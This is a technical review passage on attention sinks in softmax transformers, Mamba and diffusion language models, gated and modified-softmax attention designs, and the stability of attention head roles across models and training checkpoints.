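When BOS had always been the first token in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 130. The model had come to depend on BOS, as Xiao and colleagues' model depended on its dedicated sink token. But a sink rate of 28% gave the same loss as a rate of 83%, at least at this model size, so these results don't show that more sinks make a better model.

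### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink for a task similar to Guo and colleagues'. Each text consists of BOS followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger at a random position. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

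The theorem for a single attention layer says that a small enough error forces a sink. With probability as close to 1 as desired, attention to BOS is then as close to 1 as desired at every position except the trigger. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the head gives some fixed share of its attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero.
2. The value matrix must then turn that token's content into almost nothing.
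3. Because the content is random, this applies to a whole range of tokens, including pairs that differ clearly in one coordinate.
4. At the trigger, such a pair should produce clearly different averages, but the head can no longer tell the two apart.

BOS avoids the contradiction because its content never varies and isn't part of the average.

With ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, a single layer can solve the task perfectly with no attention to BOS. When Ran-Milo trained small models on 16-token sequences, those with softmax attention developed strong sinks, while those with ReLU attention developed none. Guo and colleagues had seen the same difference on their task. The proof also covers other kinds of attention if the weights add up to at least some fixed amount and adding a token never increases the weight of another.

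For models with several layers, the theorem shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head had almost no sink. The theorem covers only stacked attention layers, without MLPs or residual connections, and it measures a model by its worst error on any input. In a full Transformer, a head could write the average everywhere, and an MLP could then cancel it at every position that has no trigger. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about a head that must produce nothing by itself. The evidence that many heads in language models have to do this is still mostly examples, such as the code head in Llama and the apostrophe head in Gemma.

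### First tokens without softmax

Ran-Milo states that sinks don't appear in Mamba, a type of model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues reported something very similar to a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B (*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*).

Mamba has no attention weights, but one can rewrite the output of its main layer at position $l$ as a weighted sum of the inputs so far. In each channel, the weight on an earlier input $x_j$ is

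$$A_{lj} = (x_l^\top S\, x_j)\;\Delta(x_j)\;\exp\Bigl(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta(x_k)\Bigr)$$

The matrix $S$ compares the two tokens, $\Delta$ controls how much each token changes the running summary, and $a$ controls how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. Nguyen and colleagues calculated these weights for 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and adapted the sink rate to them. The weights concentrated more on the first token in deeper layers, and this pattern dominated in the last layers.

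The weights can be negative and needn't sum to one, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with sink rates in Transformers. The finding counts against the broader claim that sinks come fundamentally from normalised attention weights. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because softmax can force sinks on one task without being the only possible cause.

The first token may play a quite different role in Mamba. In a simplified model with continuous depth, Nguyen and colleagues proved that the vectors of almost all later tokens converge to the first token's vector or its opposite. This resembles the loss of differences between tokens that Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent. If the proof applies to real Mamba models, concentration on the first token may be a result of too much mixing between tokens rather than a way to limit it.

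### Sinks that move

Diffusion language models use softmax but have no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. They start with a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks in three such models. In LLaDA-8B, sinks form on punctuation, white space and end-of-text tokens, and often move or vanish between steps. In Dream-7B, they tend to move from right to left as words replace the mask tokens. MMaDA-8B has fewer sinks, and most stay in place.

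They then blocked attention to the strongest sinks and measured the share of GSM8K mathematics problems each model solved:

| Model | Intact | One sink blocked | Five blocked | Ten blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Only Llama, which generates text from left to right, failed when it lost a single sink. Rulli and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model becomes less confident about tokens that depend on a blocked sink, so it fills in others first. Another token may instead take over as the sink. In that case, the diffusion models need a sink as much as Llama does, but not any particular one.

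Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 ordinary tokens in *One Token Is Enough* (2026). In LLaDA, a diffusion language model, the sinks' value vectors averaged 2.36 in length, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary tokens. The difference was similar in Dream, another diffusion model. They also trained diffusion models with an extra token that every position could attend to but that attended only to itself. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the extra token raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 35% to 49%. Results also improved on most of the other tests.

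The extra token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the beginning, with 48% on HellaSwag. A sink therefore doesn't need to come first when every position can attend to it, which fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary language models use the first token.

### Sinks as carriers of information

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two readings of a sink. One is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, and the other is a staging area for information the model will collect later. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) makes the most detailed case that sinks pass information on, through a mechanism it calls "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of later tokens. The head then copies the sink's value vector to all of them, which tags them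 with a common mark. Later layers can use the mark to treat these tokens as a group.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan illustrate this mechanism with the task of averaging all numbers after a separator. In the sequence 4, 7, separator, 2, 6, the 2 and the 6 attend to the separator in the first layer and receive a large value in a channel reserved for the tag. The 4 and the 7 come before the separator and can't attend to it, so they stay untagged. The separator starts with a large negative value in the same channel, which cancels its own tag. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all tagged tokens, and the output is the average of 2 and 6. They say they prove that such tasks require the mechanism, but their theorem shows only that a particular choice of weights solves the task this way. It doesn't rule out other solutions.

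The evidence from Phi-3 Medium is suggestive. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs grouped by which sink each token attended to. Similar groups appeared in layer 17, which shows that the grouping persists but not that the model uses it.

They also compared ways of pruning, or removing, half of the model's weights. A method that keeps a simple, low-rank part of the weight matrices preserved sinks that two other methods lost. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the pruned models did about equally well without examples, but the one that kept its sinks improved more when given up to five examples. The low-rank part may do more than produce sinks, so this comparison can't isolate the tag's effect.

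Zhang, Khan and Papyan's explanation conflicts less with earlier accounts of the first token than it seems to, because they accept those accounts and apply their own to later sinks, whose positions depend on the text. The off-switch view doesn't easily explain why a head would need two sinks. A separator in the middle of a text can also use information from earlier tokens, whereas the first token in an ordinary language model can attend only to itself.

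A head that attends to a sink could still write something even if the sink carries no information about the text. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its attention on a sink writes nothing only if the sink's value vector is zero. With less than full attention, the other tokens can cancel part of the sink's contribution. If the value vectors have the average lengths found in LLaDA (2.36 for the sink and 7.60 for other tokens), complete cancellation is impossible once the sink gets more than about 76% of the attention, where $0.76 \times 2.36$ is about equal to $0.24 \times 7.60$. Unless $W_O$ removes the remainder, such heads write a small vector. Later layers could ignore it or use it as a signal that the head found no match.

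Deleting a sink should do damage under all of these views, so it can't distinguish between them. A more informative test would keep the attention weights fixed and change only the sink's value vector. If the sink is purely an off switch, replacing the vector with zero should do little harm. If it supplies a useful constant, replacing the vector with zero should do harm, but replacing it with its average over many texts should not. If it stores information about the particular text, even the average should do harm.

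Sun, Chen and colleagues' edits to massive activations come close to this test. The model performed as well with the activations set to their average values as with the real ones, which counts against the idea that they store information about the text. Setting them to zero damaged the model, but this result is harder to interpret because the edit affects the first token's key as well as its value and may have destroyed the sink. For later sinks, one could remove the shared mark from the tagged tokens and see whether few-shot accuracy falls.

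*BOS Summary* (2026) studies what information a sink can be made to carry. It removes the causal mask for the BOS token alone while the model reads the prompt, so that BOS can collect information from all the other tokens.

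## Models built without attention sinks (2023 to 2026)

If attention sinks mainly let a head write nothing, a model with another way to do that shouldn't need them. Since 2023, researchers have tried both changing the softmax so that a head's weights can sum to less than one and multiplying each head's output by a learned factor.

### Adding one to the denominator

The modified softmax that Xiao and colleagues tested, which adds 1 to the denominator, matches one that Evan Miller proposed in a July 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*. Miller wanted models to take up less memory. Storing their numbers in fewer bits saves memory but works badly when a few values are far larger than the rest, and researchers at Qualcomm had traced such outliers to the softmax in attention. Miller argued that softmax forces every head to produce some output, even when no output would be useful.

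With the extra 1 in the denominator, the weights can all approach zero. If four tokens each score −5, the ordinary softmax weights are 0.25 each and sum to 1, while the modified weights sum to only 0.026. The ratios between the weights stay the same.

Miller ran no experiments, and the model that Xiao and colleagues trained this way still used its first tokens as sinks. One possible reason is that the constant acts like an extra token whose score is always 0. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every real token would need a score of about −9 to bring their total weight down to a tenth.

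### A learned term for each head

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 with 117 and 21 billion parameters, let each head learn the size of the term added to the softmax denominator. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this allows a head to attend to no tokens. In alternating layers, attention is limited to a window of the latest 128 tokens, so the first token soon drops out and can't serve as a sink there for long.

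Adding a term $e^b$ is the same as using ordinary softmax and then multiplying the head's output by a gate, as Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. Let $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$ be the ordinary denominator, so that $\log Z$ is the "logsumexp" of the scores. Then

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\sigma\bigl(\text{logsumexp}(s) - b\bigr)$$

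where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. Suppose a head sees four tokens and has learned $b = 3$, so that $e^b$ is 20.1. If all four scores are 0, the gate is 4/24.1, or 0.17. If one score rises to 5, $Z$ becomes 151.4 and the gate is 151.4/171.5, or 0.88. The head is nearly silent until it finds a match.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary sink does the same thing. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head's output is a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, multiplied by one minus the attention to the first token. This factor is again a sigmoid, with the first token's score in place of $b$. That score depends on the query, so an ordinary head can set a different threshold for each current token, while a gpt-oss head's threshold is fixed. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) also argues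 that the learned term gives limited control over the weights.

Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value vector to zero in models with ordinary attention, and performance hardly changed. This favours the off-switch account over the ideas that the sink supplies a useful constant or stores information about the text.

They argue that using a real token for this purpose leaves less room to tell tokens apart, because queries have to stay close to the first token's key and the other keys have to stay away from it. Their plots show this division in models with ordinary attention but not in models with a learned term or a separate gate. The plots don't show how much the division harms predictions. The learned term may not always remove the sink. Fu and colleagues saw no sinks in their attention maps, but Yang and Song's experiments on hidden states found sinks at the first token in gpt-oss.

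### Gating a head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave the gate its own weights, so that it no longer depends on the attention scores. In their best design, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O\Bigl(\sigma(W_G\, x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j\Bigr)$$

where $W_G$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate acts after the head has averaged the values and before $W_O$. It depends on the current token's vector $x_i$, and each head has its own.

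The model has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and each version was trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the largest activation, averaged over layers, and the average share of attention that went to the first token.

| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
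| On each head's output, one value per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same setting for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

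Only a gate that can turn off a particular head for a particular current token nearly removes the sink. Gating ablations on 7-billion-parameter models by Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed the same pattern. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token a head attends to, so it can't turn the head off for one current token and leave it on for another. The value gate still cut the largest activation by almost 90%, which is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

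Gates on the queries, on the keys or after $W_O$ barely improved perplexity. The best gate lowered the loss by about 0.045 nats, and its 201 million extra parameters don't fully explain the gain. When Qiu and colleagues used the same number of extra parameters to add heads instead, perplexity fell only to 5.953. A gate with one value per head reached 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters.

However, much of the improvement seems to have little to do with sinks. The gate that never drops below 0.5 left the sink almost intact and still achieved nearly half of the reduction in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are both linear and would otherwise act as a single matrix of limited rank. Normalising each head's output without a gate also adds a nonlinearity, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847.

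Gating also made training more stable. In 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 worsened perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gating, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a longer run with larger batches, the ungated model failed to train at the higher rate. Gating's smaller activations may partly explain the stability, since large activations cause rounding errors, but they can't fully explain it, because limiting the size of each block's output didn't fix the ungated model.

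The effect on loss varies a lot between set-ups. In a 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13, which is a drop in loss of about 0.008 nats. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of only about 0.004 nats in models with 1.5 billion parameters and standard starting weights. With much smaller starting weights, which strengthened the sink, the gain was about 0.047 nats.

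### Quiet heads without sinks

A model can therefore do at least as well with hardly any attention sink, and the gate seems to serve the same purpose. In the best design, the average gate value was only 0.116. The average size of the heads' outputs fell from 0.71 before the gate to 0.05 after it, close to the size in the ungated model. Fu and colleagues also found many heads that were mostly shut in Llama-3.1-8B (which has an ordinary sink), gpt-oss-20b (a learned term) and Qwen3-Next (a separate gate).

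The most plausible interpretation is that many heads need to produce little output at many positions, and that attending to the first token is only one way to do this. Results with other attention functions are consistent with this. In Ran-Milo's tests, ReLU attention solved the trigger task without a sink, and the billion-parameter sigmoid model of Gu and colleagues had very few sinks and only slightly higher loss.

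These models don't establish why quiet heads are useful. A closed gate stops a head from writing irrelevant information and also limits mixing between positions, so both the off-switch account and Barbero and colleagues' account predict that a gate could replace a sink. Some of this inactivity may even be wasteful. When Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters with a penalty for using heads unevenly, performance improved with all three kinds of attention. The model with normalised heads is also hard to reconcile with the idea that heads must be able to go quiet, since normalisation gives every head's output a standard length. Perhaps its heads wrote in a fixed direction that $W_O$ then removed, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

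### What the gate does to the sink's contribution

A gate could simply shrink everything a head writes, or it could weaken the sink's contribution in particular. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, tried to separate the two. When many positions attend to one token, they all receive a share of the same vector, so their outputs become similar. Let $Y$ be the matrix of a head's outputs, with $n$ positions as rows and $d$ channels as columns. If the value vectors were random and unrelated, with variance 1, the average similarity between positions would be

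$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{d}\,YY^\top\right] = AA^\top = \sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ is the column of attention weights that token $j$ receives. A sink has a column of large weights, and it can add one eigenvalue that stands out from the rest, which they call a spike.

According to random matrix theory, a spike stands out from noise of variance 1 only if its strength exceeds $\sqrt{n/d}$, where $n$ is the number of positions and $d$ is the number of channels. With 512 positions and 128 channels, this threshold is 2, so a spike of strength 4 is visible. If a gate shuts the head at three quarters of the positions, spread evenly, the spike's strength among the remaining 128 is only 1. The threshold is also 1, so the spike no longer stands out. Real gates reduce outputs by varying amounts and also change the noise, so Kim and colleagues treat this calculation only as a guide.

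They then compared outputs before and after the gate in a Qwen model with a billion parameters. The spikes shrank, and the strongest remaining pattern was less closely tied to the sinks. But the effect was only slightly selective. Before rescaling, patterns closely tied to sinks kept 4.7% of their energy and other patterns kept 4.4%. A clear difference appeared only after rescaling every channel to the same variance, when the sink patterns kept 74% and the others kept 95%. This difference mostly vanished when one average value replaced the separate gate values for each channel. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, one gate value per head was enough to remove most first-token attention, so this selectivity is probably not the main reason sinks disappear.

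During training, every position that attends to the first token sends a gradient back to that token's value vector, and a gate at the attending position scales its contribution down. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia models of 410 million parameters with and without gates. The gradient at the first token's value vector was 25.4 times the average for other tokens without gates and 5.7 times with them. The largest activation was 320 without gates and 67 with them. These results fit an earlier proposal, which they build on, that massive activations grow in response to concentrated gradients. Less attention to the first token would also reduce its gradient, but when they held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed in the Qwen model, the gate still greatly reduced that gradient.

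### Released models and very long texts

By late 2026, several large models used one of these designs. According to Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 uses a learned term and recent Qwen models use a gate. Su and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned term. Kimi K3 has gates in the 24 of its 93 layers that attend to the whole text, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*.

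| Design | What sets the gate | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | Attention left over from the first token | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 |
| Learned term in the denominator | Attention scores and a fixed threshold | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash |
| Separate gate | The current token's vector | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Kimi K3 |

Gating may matter most when a model handles texts longer than those it trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained a gated and an ungated model to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended both to 128,000 by changing the position encoding, without further training. The table gives both models' scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests on long texts.

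| Text length in tokens | Ungated | Gated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000, before stretching | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 4,000, after stretching | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000, after stretching | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000, after stretching | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before their context windows were extended, the two models performed about equally well, so the sink didn't prevent the ungated model from using long texts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the new position encoding disrupts the attention scores that a sink depends on, whereas a gate computed from the current token's vector is less affected, though they don't have a theoretical explanation.

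A learned term helped much less in the tests of Gollapudi and colleagues. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to pick the document that answers a question. It was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000, or about a million tokens. Training with a learned term in each layer raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to 2.5% when the term was switched off for the test and 2.8% when it was left on. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy to roughly 17%.

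The gate formula helps explain the difference. A gate scales all of a head's weights equally, so it can't increase the right document's share relative to thousands of wrong ones. Larger scores can increase that share by widening the gaps between documents. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the term is a good off switch, since the difficulty here was finding the right document among too many.

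*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reported that, as of September 2026, nobody had published measurements of first-token attention beyond 128,000 tokens. The paper's pilot used models with about a million parameters and texts of up to 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered first-token attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but three ungated models that differed only in their random seeds ranged from 9% to 46%. The gates had not learned to close, since their average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model.

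Changing the training objective had a clearer effect. When the loss covered only the final answer instead of every position, first-token attention in the ungated model fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most positions no longer had to produce a useful prediction, so training put less pressure on the heads there to keep their output small.

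## Whether head types keep their roles across models and training (2023 to 2026)

Researchers identified many head types by studying one fully trained model, GPT-2 small. Other models have heads with the same attention patterns, but those heads may affect the output differently. A head may also lose its role or take on a new one as training continues.

### The same algorithm with different heads

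The main evidence for stability comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks, including name completion and greater-than. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then scored its heads for known behaviours such as induction, succession and copying names.

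The order of events was similar across most model sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training and began to solve the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned name completion.

Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

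Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same by measuring how much of each step in the name circuit came from the expected types of head. For the last step, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads by the direct effect of all heads. They did the same for the heads that influence the name movers and for those that influence the S-inhibition heads. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. These shares didn't change sharply when individual heads switched roles.

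The circuits differed in some ways. All but the smallest of these models used duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the wrong name's logit and so improve performance. According to Tigges and colleagues, earlier layers in Pythia already predict both names strongly, and these heads suppress the name that occurs more often.

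The evidence is weaker for the early steps because any head there with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could count as the expected type, subject to a manual check. All the models also come from one family and share training data, so the study can't show whether other families use the same algorithm.

### Name completion in three models

Yongzhong Xu compared models from different families in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary Transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

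Xu chose heads by their attention patterns and mean-ablated each group. For name completion, the "name movers" were the five heads whose attention from the last position most favoured the right name over the repeated one. The "S-inhibition heads" were five heads that attended mainly to the repeated name. As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for random heads in brackets.

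| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. The effects of the name movers in OLMoE and the S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo were well outside the usual range for random heads, but the effect of OLMo's name movers was not. Xu does not compare the previous-token heads with ten random draws of heads, although they had by far the largest effect. Eight of Pythia's heads, or 6%, were previous-token heads, compared with about 3% in each of the other models.

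Accuracy alone can also miss some effects of removing heads. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, removing only the name movers slightly improved performance. But when Xu removed both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell to 38%, compared with about 57% when only the S-inhibition heads were removed. Pythia's name movers therefore seem to matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone, much as GPT-2's backup heads matter once other heads are removed.

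### Successor sequences and the other tasks

All three models continued between 76% and 81% of 118 short sequences of days, months and numbers correctly. Xu looked for successor heads among those that attend from the last item to itself:

| Model | Five chosen heads removed | Five random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

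The results of these controls vary too much to show whether the chosen heads are special. In Pythia, removing random heads changed accuracy by +1 to −73 points. Many of the heads in this test are in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads can damage the model's basic processing of its input.

The test also provides little evidence about successor heads as Gould and colleagues define them, by a head's output. All five heads chosen in OLMo come before the first MLP, so they can't receive its output, which Gould and colleagues' score assumes as input. Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one.

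The other two tasks were greater-than and variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and then answers a question about one of them. Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main type of head at a similar effect size. This conclusion depends on how similar the effects have to be, because previous-token heads mattered most for variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points out of 79 in OLMo and 38 out of 91 in OLMoE, about 41% of the original accuracy in each case. The differences in name completion are better evidence that models vary.

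Xu also suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. The evidence comes from only three tasks in one model, and on the greater-than task, the previous-token heads only narrowly beat the task's own candidate heads, by about 6 points to 5.

### Conflicting figures for GPT-2 small

Xu states that GPT-2 small can't do name completion. The right name was its top prediction in only 13% of prompts and was more likely than the repeated name in 57%. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is far above 13% but lower than 99.3%, perhaps because the right name had to be more likely than every other token, not just the other name.

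The prompts are unlikely to be the cause, since Xu's closely resemble Wang and colleagues' standard example. Xu probably tested a different model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which sets out Xu's method, "GPT-2 124M" is a model trained on the FineWeb-10B web text with nanoGPT, a public reimplementation. It is the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but has different weights.

Xu also writes that, among the models considered, only those with about a billion active parameters do the task reliably, but Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models learn it at 160 million parameters and up. Neither conflict changes the measurements on the three larger models. However, Xu apparently never tried the selection method on OpenAI's GPT-2 small, whose name circuit is known in detail and would have provided a direct check.

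### When induction heads and sinks form

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu followed the same three models through up to ten checkpoints each. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B and ending in A. Xu divided each head's attention to a target by its average attention to other positions. A head counted as an induction head if its ratio for the token after the first A was at least 50, and as a sink head if its ratio for the first token was at least 30 and no other pattern scored higher. A head reaches these ratios with about 16% and 11% of its attention on the target, so the sink threshold is much lower than the 30% average that Gu and colleagues used.

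The table gives the first checkpoint that met each criterion, in billions of training tokens.

| Criterion | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Sinks in at least 10% of heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks in at least half of heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo and OLMoE, measuring from the first three induction heads to the point at which half of all heads have sinks. If the threshold is 10% of heads instead, the gap in OLMoE is only a factor of two, and 3.5% of its heads already had sinks at the earliest checkpoint, 20 billion tokens. Xu's figures for OLMo are inconsistent, since one passage places the first sink at 10 billion tokens but the counts show none until after 52 billion.

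The results show that sinks keep spreading long after the first induction heads appear, but they don't establish whether sinks or induction heads appear first. In Gu and colleagues' small models, sinks had already emerged after 1 to 2 billion tokens.

In OLMo, the share of heads with sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in OLMoE it rose gradually. Xu attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, reasoning that both models were trained on the same dataset, DCLM. However, the *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), published by Ai2, the institute that released the model, gives the training data as Dolma. If the card is correct, the difference could come from the data instead.

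In all three models, layers 0 and 1 had no sink heads at any checkpoint. Sinks formed first in the middle layers and spread outwards. In OLMoE they did not reach layer 2 until about halfway through training, and in Pythia they never reached layers 2 or 3.

Xu calls the absence of sinks in the first two layers a property of the architecture. But Xiao and colleagues' model with a dedicated sink token attended to that token in every layer, and a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to BOS. A narrower explanation based on position embeddings fits these cases better. All three of Xu's models use rotary position embeddings, so the vectors that enter layer 0 contain no position information. A head there can detect a special token like BOS, but it can't detect that an ordinary word is first, and Xu's test sequences begin with filler text. This doesn't fully explain layer 1, which could use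 information from layer 0.

### Induction heads that change roles

Xu then compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. The overlap, where 1 would mean identical sets, was 0.33 in Pythia (two shared heads out of six), 0.33 in OLMo (one out of three) and 0.29 in OLMoE (two out of seven). OLMo kept its one early induction head and gained two more, so a low overlap doesn't always mean that heads were replaced. Pythia and OLMoE each lost three early induction heads. Sink heads all kept their role.

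To find out whether the former induction heads still mattered, Xu removed them from the fully trained models:

| Head | Attention pattern at the end | Change in induction accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, three former induction heads | First token | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE 10.2, former induction head | First token | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE 6.1, former induction head | Earlier copy of the current token | −3.1 points |
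| OLMoE 3.15, never an induction head | Earlier copy of the current token | −3.2 points |

Removing the three Pythia heads reduced performance by 10.2 points when they were still induction heads. The heads that became attention sinks seem to have lost their causal role, while head 6.1 still had a causal role as a duplicate-token head.

The measurements are fragile, however. At the end of training, the intact models got only about 4 to 5% of the test sequences right (about 80 of 2,000 in Pythia). In one control in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing eleven random heads from Pythia raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight more random draws gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28%. Xu therefore compared the former induction heads with several random sets, and the effects of heads 6.1 and 3.15 clearly differed from those of the random sets. A change of 0.3 points can't rule out a small remaining role.

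Xu says that finding an earlier copy of the current token is a step in the induction circuit, but that is true only of the version that shifts positions, which doesn't work with rotary embeddings. Heads 6.1 and 3.15 may instead add a second encoding of the current token to the induction heads' queries, as similar heads did in the causal scrubbing experiments.

Random starting weights also affect which heads take on a role. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories and a task of recalling a code word. The heads the method picked out were all in layer 0 in one run and in layers 5 to 7 in the others. Further training on similar text had less effect, and the FineWeb model kept the same five induction heads after about half a billion more tokens from another collection of web pages. The three larger models each come from a single training run, so it isn't known how much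 their differences are due to chance.

### What an attention pattern leaves out

A label based only on attention is a hypothesis about what a head does in one model at one checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues required a head to pass a behavioural test and also to affect the task when they patched it. Xu grouped heads for name completion using only the attention test. In GPT-2 small, that test could group name movers with negative name movers, because both attend to "Mary". Removing a mixed group might have little effect or even improve performance, as it did in Pythia.

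The S-inhibition label has a similar problem. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the repeated name's logit, but in GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads do this, not S-inhibition heads. Both types can attend to the repeated name from the last position, but path patching could distinguish them by testing whether a head acts through the name movers' queries or directly on the logits.

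The Pythia results from Tigges and colleagues also conflict less with Xu's than they seem to. Tigges and colleagues measured direct effects for the last step of the circuit, while Xu measured the total effect of removing heads, which self-repair can make much smaller.

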